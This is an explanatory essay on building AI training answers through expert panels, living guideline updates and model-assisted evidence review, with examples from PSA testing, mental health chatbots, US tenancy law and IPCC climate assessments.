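Developers of a living guideline search for new evidence at regular intervals and update single recommendations without waiting to redo the whole document. NHMRC's *Living evidence and guidelines* recommends searching every three to six months. It suggests this approach when the topic matters a lot to clinicians, the current advice is uncertain, and new evidence is likely soon. PSA testing meets all three conditions. If a small new study agrees with the current advice, the developers can put it on a list and wait for more data. Each update costs far less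 than a traditional one, but updates are more frequent.

Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, surveyed people who worked on the Australian stroke guideline, whose developers search for new studies every month. More than half of those who answered the question about workload said theirs had increased, and some people worried about long-term funding. Most topics may not need monthly searches. In *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?*, participants assessed half of the guideline's topics and thought monthly searches were necessary for only 6% of them. They more often chose every six months or every year.

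A lack of funding can prevent living updates altogether. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension* describes a group that wanted to update its pregnancy guideline this way but lacked steady funding for the specialists and software. A large AI company should be able to fund this more easily than a medical society can.

*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* reports that, even in a fast-moving field, half of the recommendations lasted at least 739 days. If panel answers went out of date at the same constant rate, about 29% would need changing in the first year (1 − 0.5^(365/739)), or 58 of the 200 in the example. The developer would also have to retrain the model, which keeps the old advice until then.

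### Which questions should go to a panel?

A panel helps most when a question is disputed and also common or dangerous. A wrong answer to the man with crushing chest pain could kill him, but doctors agree on what he should do, so one writer and a careful checker are enough.

A company that runs a chatbot can count how often people ask each question, and others can use search data. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* (2024), researchers collected 3,975 popular Google searches about allergic rhinitis, which includes hay fever, and found 37 questions in them. They also asked a language model to suggest questions as if it were a patient or a clinician, and got 22 relevant ones. The final guideline had 39 questions, including 6 from these two sources that the panel had not thought of.

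A clinician can find dangerous questions by rating the worst plausible result of a wrong answer. Disputed questions are harder to find. The developer can compare guidelines from different bodies, or ask two doctors to answer separately, but doing this for thousands of questions is expensive.

Disagreement between models may be a cheap first filter. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models from different companies label 6,595 remarks by maths tutors, using a codebook (written rules for applying each label). They measured disagreement over each remark as

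D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c ÷ log₂ n,

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. If six models split three to three over whether to recommend a PSA test, D is 0.39. If they split five to one, it is 0.25.

The measure did identify difficult cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models' combined answers scored 0.30 against the experts' labels on the ten labels with the most disagreement, and 0.66 on the ten with the least.

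Two experts then each spent just under three hours labelling 60 disputed remarks and writing down their reasons. A model used their work to rewrite the codebook. With the new version, the six models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, up from 53.4%. A codebook that the same experts had refined over six months reached 57.8%. The three hours don't include those six months, which the experts had already spent learning the task.

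When the experts edited changes that a model had drafted, accuracy barely changed (52.0–53.7%). This was one tutoring project with two experts, so the result may not apply to medicine. But it suggests that doctors' time may be better spent judging hard cases and explaining their reasoning than correcting a model's drafts.

Models trained on similar text can agree on a wrong answer, and the filter will miss these errors. A developer should therefore also send doctors a random sample of questions on which the models agree. Asking one model the same question many times is an even weaker filter. In the value dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues tested, a typical model gave almost the same answer every time, even in the cases where physicians disagreed most.

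### Letting models do the evidence work

*GUIDE* describes a system in which two models from different companies, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, independently search for studies, screen them and extract the data. Another model compares the results and sends them to a doctor if they differ, for instance if the two sets of search results overlap by less than half. Doctors always check the question at the start and make the final decision on the recommendation.

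Two cataract specialists used the system to update the same recommendation as the human team. The update took 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of the specialists' time. Screening the studies, extracting the data and rating the evidence took 51 of those 65 minutes, compared with 138 hours for the human team. Both teams replaced advice against the lenses with advice to consider them. Fifteen outside eye specialists then rated the two versions without knowing which was which. Ten approved of the version written with AI and 11 approved of the human team's.

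That is a very large saving for a similar result, but it comes from only one question, and 15 raters are too few to show that the versions are equally good. The comparison is also uneven because the 192 minutes are working time and the 23 days are calendar time. The human team had a committee of eight, while models played most members of the other panel, including the patient. A model can list the problems that patients report with these lenses, but it has no experience from which to judge whether they are worth putting up with.

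A developer could use the system to review the evidence and keep a human panel. With 65 minutes of work from each of two specialists added to the earlier estimate, a newly reviewed answer would cost about $6,300, compared with $74,000 when people do the whole review.

The system also did well on 12 eye questions from guidelines by NICE, which writes national guidelines for England. It found 89% of the studies that the guidelines had used, matched 86% of the certainty ratings, and reached a consistent recommendation for 11 of the 12 questions. When the researchers removed the experts and the cross-checking between models, the system found 80% of the studies and matched 69% of the ratings. They removed both at once, so we can't tell how much the experts alone contributed. The models may have seen these guidelines in training, but the system's recommendations also agreed in direction with NICE's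 on six questions from guidelines published after the models' release.

Its weak point is that the checking model flags data only when the other two models disagree, so it doesn't catch a number that both miss. In the eye questions, about 2% of the data was missed this way. In tests on four other specialties, omissions rose to 19%. Newer models would probably miss less.

Models do less well without this kind of help. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 AI systems on writing reference documents about tumours, and the best scored 0.631 out of 1. These documents classify tumours and don't recommend treatments, so the score only roughly indicates how well a model would write a guideline.

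### Adding a model to the panel

*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) describes a Google project that kept the human experts but used small panels of six, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an extra respondent. Speed and Metwally first tested whether Gemini could reproduce the conclusions of six published consensus documents. It fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions, though another passage in the paper gives 84% of 32. They told Gemini to use only evidence from before each document, but that instruction couldn't remove what it may have learned about the conclusions in training.

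A fairer test used a new panel of six sleep specialists. Gemini took the same side as most of them on 19 of 20 statements about insomnia. The exception concerned a newer group of sleeping pills, which Gemini endorsed for their short-term benefits, while the specialists were cautious because long-term data were lacking. The specialists also gave reasons based on experience and practicality, which Gemini did not, so it is more useful for summarizing the literature than as another expert on the panel.

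In a study of strength training, small panels reached some form of consensus on all 159 items, but only 60 were rated "strong". Another 94 were "conditional", meaning the experts' ratings varied but the facilitator judged that their reasons shared the same conditions. Those conditions are useful to someone writing a training answer because they show what the advice depends on, but they shouldn't count as proof that the experts agreed.

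Speed and Metwally also found that the sixth expert added no new kinds of reasons. Six people may therefore be enough to collect the points an answer should cover, but they are too few to show how opinions are divided across a whole profession.

### Replacing the panel with models

*How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) went further and used panels with no people. In 2024, the team asked three models 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology that 24 experts had already answered in a Delphi study. Each "panel" was a single model answering every question five times, with no feedback between answers. The ranges cover three settings for how random the answers were.

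| Panel | Questions with consensus |
|---|---|
| 24 human experts | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83–86% |
| GPT-4o | 93–99% |
| Llama 3 | 89–100% |

Llama 3 reached consensus on all 180 questions at its least random setting, including the 39 on which the experts had not. At that setting a model gives its most likely answer nearly every time, so its answers will agree whether they are right or wrong. Its ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46% of the questions. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that more agreement among a model's answers does not make them more valid. The questions were mostly forecasts for 2030, so nobody can yet check who was right.

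He and colleagues simulated debates between two experts who had initially disagreed about 336 remarks by tutors and later agreed on a label for each. They gave each of two copies of GPT-4o one expert's original labels and had the copies debate for up to ten rounds. The debates ended on the experts' agreed label 52.1% of the time. When each copy also received a profile drawn from its expert's doctoral thesis, the figure was 47.6%.

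If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, tossing a coin would have matched them half the time. The researchers counted unfinished debates as wrong, but excluding them raises the figures to only about 59% and 53%. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better. But the experts had reasons for changing their minds that may not be in the transcripts of the lessons.

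### Why agreement between models proves little

Five answers from one model are closer to one opinion than to five. For example, five copies of a model trained before November 2026 would probably all give the same outdated answer, that the American Cancer Society leaves the decision about PSA testing to each man.

Using different models helps only partly. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of models that judge debates, found strong agreement among leading models and traced part of it to model families and their shared training data. Accuracy estimates based on that agreement did not reliably match the official scores. Models may also tend not to object. In the debates in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models almost never reported strong disagreement with one another.

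When models do start from different beliefs, discussion may not help them find the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) grouped a person with two model judges, one primed with sound beliefs and the other with mistaken ones. The two models agreed in 36% of groups before hearing a debate and in 34% after hearing and discussing it. Models can therefore keep disagreeing after a good argument, and when they do agree, shared training can be the reason.

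### Training a model on what similar models wrote

Suppose a model drafts a training answer that includes an outdated dose, and a doctor with two minutes to read it misses the error. The developer trains a second model on the answer, and a third model with similar training gives the second model's output full marks. Three models and a doctor now appear to agree on the dose, though nobody has checked it against a source.

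He and colleagues saw this go wrong on a small scale when they treated labels on which models agreed as correct and used them to try to improve the codebook automatically. On a separate set of remarks, accuracy fell from 55.0% with the original codebook to 48.7% with one method and 51.2% with another.

Model drafts can still be useful if they contain information the new model lacks, such as a recent trial result or a guideline passage that a doctor has checked. They are riskiest when a model writes them without sources and the doctor only approves the text. Doctors can reduce the risk by recording their own answers before they see the draft. The developer also needs to know that the doctors wrote those answers without AI. Unell and colleagues banned their doctors from using AI and enforced the rule with time-tracking software and regular screenshot checks.

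A developer can also measure how well the checking works by planting errors in some of the drafts. If doctors find 35 of 50 planted errors (70%) and 140 real ones, there were probably about 200 real errors (140 ÷ 0.7), of which about 60 are still in the training set. The true numbers will be higher if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely for errors that both doctors and models make.

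## Does the method work for law, mental health and other fields?

Other fields can borrow most of a guideline panel's procedure, but they often lack the graded evidence that lets a panel base its recommendations on more than its members' opinions. Medicine has that evidence because researchers measure what happens to patients. Medicine also suits the method because similar questions keep coming up, doctors recognise certain bodies' recommendations, and people mostly agree on what a good result is, even if they weigh longer life against side effects differently.

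The table compares three other fields on these points. The American Law Institute (ALI) is a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors that publishes summaries of US law. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research.

| What the method needs | Mental health chatbots | US law | Climate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of outcomes | Many on treatments, few on what a chatbot should say | Few; statutes and court decisions take their place | Observations and models, but no trials on whole planets |
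| Questions in a standard form | Partly; the meaning depends on the conversation | Partly; the answer depends on place, date and facts | Yes, for the physical science |
| A recognised body | Yes for treatment, not yet for chatbots | Courts and legislatures; the ALI has only influence | The IPCC, which does not recommend policies |
| Agreement on a good result | Often disputed | The two sides usually want opposite results | Yes for predictions, no for policy |

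### Mental health

Psychiatrists have trials and guidelines for treating depression and psychosis, so a panel could answer "Do antidepressants work?" much as it would answer the PSA question. Those trials compared treatments, so they are less useful for deciding how a chatbot should reply to someone who says they feel like a burden.

SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on how chatbots could harm users' mental health. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but concluded that it is still unclear how often chatbots flatter users or invent facts, or how much this affects people. A panel that graded this evidence would have to rate most of it very low.

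It can also be hard to tell which guideline applies. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Nordgaard, 2026), 1,038 doctors from 19 countries diagnosed written psychiatric cases. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, and 66% of the diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis. Doctors often mistook schizophrenia for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder. Having more doctors vote would not remove these mistakes, because they followed a pattern.

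Experts disagree about chatbots' replies too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Djordjevic, Dadlani and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to grade models' answers with a calibrated rubric. Reliability was consistently poor, with a coefficient as low as 0.087, where 1 is perfect. This kind of coefficient also falls when all the answers are about equally good, so it may exaggerate the disagreement. Still, the average of three such scores would be a weak basis for a training target.

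### K-Bench and MentalHealthBench

*K-Bench*, a test released in September 2026, is the closest thing to a guideline process for chatbot conversations. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) set up a ten-person panel of clinicians, former patients, researchers and two AI developers. The panel met about every two weeks and turned professional bodies' ethical guidance and descriptions of competent practice into questions that a rater could answer from a transcript. It tried the questions on example conversations and kept those that members agreed were meaningful. The final rubric has 47 parts.

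Six clinicians then practised on five conversations and received individual feedback. At least three of them rated each of 151 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or none of these. The most common rating became the standard, and two researchers reviewed ties and discrepancies. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 89.4% of the time, but their agreement varied a lot with the task:

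| What the clinicians rated | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|
| The model's clinical judgement | 98.2% |
| How well the model explored the risk | 82.1% |
| How severe the risk was, all types | 75.3% |
| How severe the suicide risk was | 65.7% |

Agreement may have reached 98.2% mostly because there was little to disagree about. The models on K-Bench's leaderboard scored 99.8 out of 100 on average for clinical judgement, and the rated conversations were probably similar. Clinicians disagreed much more about severity, particularly about whether a risk was high or imminent. The right answer can be "see someone this week" for a high risk but "call an ambulance now" for an imminent one.

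Vowels and colleagues also calibrated a GPT-4o grader, which matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items. They conclude that it applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did. But 94.2% measures agreement with a standard, while 89.4% measures agreement between two people who may each depart from it. If each clinician matches the standard with probability q, independently and with two possible ratings, a pair agrees with probability

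q² + (1 − q)² = 0.894, so q ≈ 0.944.

A typical clinician would therefore match the standard about 94% of the time, as the grader did. On severity, the same calculation gives about 86% for a clinician, compared with 82.5% for the grader. The grader looks about as good as one trained clinician, which is still useful at its price.

Other tests reward different behaviour. Claude Fable 5 had K-Bench's best score for handling risk, at 96 out of 100. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health, and the same model came sixth with 0.59, though the best score was only 0.63. The tests use different conversations and criteria, so their different results don't show that either is wrong. But a developer who used one of them as a training target could end up with a model that gets a mediocre score on the other.

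Only 19 of those 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, while 112 were about mental health around pregnancy and birth. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most tests in this area have concentrated on emergencies. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts to cover everyday conversations as well. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, and that the experts came from 22 countries. Experts from so many countries should notice more of the assumptions that come from a single health system. However, the benchmark averages only about four criteria per conversation, compared with a median of 11 in HealthBench, so an answer could score well and still leave out something important.

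### What a mental health answer should look like

Most of the record-keeping transfers easily to other fields. Flathers and colleagues used a two-to-one majority to decide which conversations belonged in their set, but kept every clinician's vote. Spring Health (2026), a mental health company, opened a new safety rubric for public comment in September, as a guideline body might. Declared interests matter in these fields too, since one of K-Bench's lead researchers now works at OpenAI, whose models the test ranks, and the paper lists this.

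Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's full wording private so that developers can't train models to pass it. This makes sense for a test, but outsiders can't challenge the criteria without reading them. A developer who used the same procedure to write training answers should publish their criteria.

Grading confidence in the evidence transfers less well to these fields. K-Bench measures whether a conversation fits the rubric, and Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people sought help or felt better. A developer could record that "nine of ten clinicians agree", but should not label that agreement as moderate-certainty evidence.

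Panels would probably help most with the less obvious cases. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce tested 77 versions of AI systems and found that newer models respond much better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes struggle with requests for stories or roleplay about suicide.

Suppose someone writes that they sometimes wish they wouldn't wake up, and asks the chatbot not to send them to a helpline. One clinician might give a number immediately, in case the danger is greater than it seems. Another might ask questions first, because the person could take the number as a brush-off and stop talking. An answer can respect both positions:

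> I'm sorry things have got this bad. Are you thinking about killing yourself, or is it more that you want all of this to stop? If you might act on these thoughts, please call emergency services now and get someone to stay with you. I know you asked me not to send you to a helpline, but if you tell me which country you're in, I can give you a number to keep for a bad night. We can carry on talking either way. What has been happening?

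The PSA answer included the disagreement among experts because the man needed to know about it to make his choice. This person doesn't need to hear about a dispute between clinicians, so the developer should put the dissent in the record and leave it out of the answer.

### Law has authority in place of trials

Medical guidelines only summarize evidence about patients, so a doctor can be right even when every guideline is wrong. In law, if a state's highest court has decided what a state statute means, its decision is the law in that state, even if most law professors think the court made a mistake. An expert panel can't override that decision, no matter how many experts are on it.

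A panel is more useful when the authorities conflict or leave a gap, and the American Law Institute (ALI) has worked on this problem for a century. Its Restatements set out rules that courts have developed, with comments, examples and notes on the cases for and against. One or more Reporters, usually law professors, write the drafts. According to The ALI Adviser's *How ALI Works*, Advisers with expert knowledge commit to reviewing the drafts, and any ALI member, including non-specialists, can join a consultative group to comment. According to the ALI's *Project Life Cycle*, drafts also go to the ALI's Council and its wider membership, and both must approve the final text.

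Restatements take even longer to write than medical guidelines. Justice Goodwin Liu (2024), in *Symposium Remarks*, calls the third Restatement of Torts, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, a three-decade-long project. Some projects were never finished, according to Jenkins Law Library's *About the Restatements Series & Drafting*.

Approval also does not always mean consensus. Copyright Alliance's *ALI Copyright Restatement Project* reports that over a third of the participants resigned from a ten-year copyright project just before the ALI approved its final sections in May 2025. The Copyright Alliance represents copyright owners and opposed the project, so it is not a neutral source. But resignations on that scale can create agreement, just as dropout from a Delphi panel can. A developer who relies on a Restatement should find out who objected.

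A Restatement can also be wrong about the law in a particular US state. Suppose a tenant moves out six months before the lease ends and asks whether he owes all the remaining rent. Under the ALI's 1977 Restatement on landlords and tenants, the landlord has no duty to look for a replacement. Most states now require landlords of homes to make a reasonable effort to find one, which can greatly reduce what the tenant owes. A model trained on the Restatement alone would overstate what many tenants owe.

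### How Thomson Reuters collects legal answers

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, trained a model for law, tax and journalism in 2026. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts produced the reference labels for testing. The team first screened the instruction document. The experts then worked independently on a calibration batch of hard cases, which showed where they understood the instructions differently. They discussed only the items they disagreed on, and a neutral expert resolved any deadlocks.

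This is a sensible use of lawyers' time, and it resembles the RAND/UCLA method. But a RAND/UCLA panel can conclude "uncertain", while a neutral expert who must choose an answer to an unsettled legal question can give only one lawyer's opinion. The expert should be allowed to answer "unsettled".

Chen and colleagues also divide each reference answer into required and helpful information. A model's answer loses marks for omitting required information but not for omitting helpful information, and a grader checks its claims against both. Scores from this method correlated at 0.78 with the judgements of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 when a model gave each answer an overall mark. A model extracted the criteria from the reference answers, and experts who audited them found that about 12% needed revision. A panel could use the same division in its content sheets. For the tenant, asking which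 state he lives in would be required, and naming the Restatement would at most be helpful.

Chen and colleagues trained Thomson Reuters's model in a single stage, in which experts revised a model's answers to follow a set of written principles and the developers trained the model to prefer each revision to the original. They avoided a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning because they found that it tends to make a model forget other skills. A developer who also avoids supervised fine-tuning could still use a panel's agreed answers, by pairing each one with a model's original answer and training the model to prefer the panel's.

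### What a legal answer should look like

Recording dissent, declared interests and revision dates works for law too, and the dates matter even more than in medicine. A new statute can make an answer wrong overnight, while a century-old court decision may still be binding. Chen and colleagues point out that a valid document can still be the wrong basis for an answer, because whether it applies depends on facts outside it, such as later rulings. The record for each answer should therefore include the jurisdiction and the date someone last checked the law.

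Confidence ratings work in law if they measure the strength of legal authority. US tax advisers already have such a scale. "More likely than not" means a position has a chance above 50% of succeeding, while "substantial authority" is a lower standard. A training answer might use "the law is" for a rule in a clear statute, "courts would probably" for a rule that several lower courts have followed, and "nobody has decided this" for a question addressed only by a Restatement or academic opinion.

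The tenant did not say where he lives. A demonstration might read:

> It depends mostly on your state and on whether this was your home or a business. In most states, the landlord of a home has to make a reasonable effort to find a new tenant, and you would normally owe rent only for the time that takes. In some states, the landlord can leave the place empty and charge you until the lease ends. Which state are you in? In the meantime, it would help to check whether your lease has an early-termination clause and to keep any messages from people who want to move in.

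Both positions are correct here, but in different states. If courts in his own state had disagreed, the answer should explain the best argument for each side and what could happen to him if he relied on the one that lost.

A panel can agree on what the law is, even though it could not agree on one outcome that is good for both parties to a lawsuit, since they want opposite results. To test a model, a developer could have it answer the same question for a tenant and then for the landlord, and check that the practical advice changes while the description of the law stays the same.

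### Climate science has two scales

IPCC authors use separate scales for how sure they are of a finding and how probable an outcome is. They rate confidence from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how far it agrees. GRADE's certainty ratings are the nearest medical equivalent. For probability, the authors use words with fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
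| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Both scales can appear in one sentence. In 2021, the IPCC judged it very likely that the world would eventually warm by between 2°C and 5°C if carbon dioxide doubled, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. With a single scale, the IPCC would have had to merge its judgements of likelihood and confidence or leave one out.

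Readers don't interpret the IPCC's probability terms as intended. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in which members of the public read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities. Their estimates were too close to 50%, which made them too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The estimates also varied with people's politics and views on climate change. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word. A later study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries.

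This matters for any training set that covers more than one field, because "likely" has another meaning in medicine. In Cochrane's PSA review, it marks moderate-certainty evidence rather than a probability of at least 66%. A model trained on both kinds of answer would use the word in both senses, and its users couldn't tell which one applied. Demonstrations should give the number wherever there is one, and say separately when the evidence is weak.

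Climate scientists also hold respectable positions outside the IPCC's central estimate. A demonstration on what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled might read:

> The best estimate is that the world would eventually warm by about 3°C. In 2021 the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, judged that the figure is likely (at least a 66% chance) to be between 2.5°C and 4°C. Some scientists expect more. In 2023, James Hansen and colleagues estimated about 4.8°C, largely from evidence about past climates. That is above the IPCC's likely range but within its very likely range (at least a 90% chance) of 2–5°C.

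The answer includes the minority view but doesn't present the two estimates as equally well supported. In the PSA case, major guideline bodies disagreed with each other, so giving both positions similar space was reasonable. Here, one research group disagrees with an assessment of the whole field. A model that learned to give both sides of every dispute equal space would mislead people about this one.

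The IPCC already publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies and requires authors to disclose conflicts of interest, so a developer can reuse much of the record. Its full assessments come out only every six or seven years, so answers need their own expiry dates and a check for newer research.

The IPCC does not tell governments which policies to adopt. If someone asks whether their country should build nuclear power stations, a demonstration can take the likely effect on emissions from IPCC reports. It would still have to set out the cost, risks and alternatives, then leave the choice to the person asking, as the PSA answer does.
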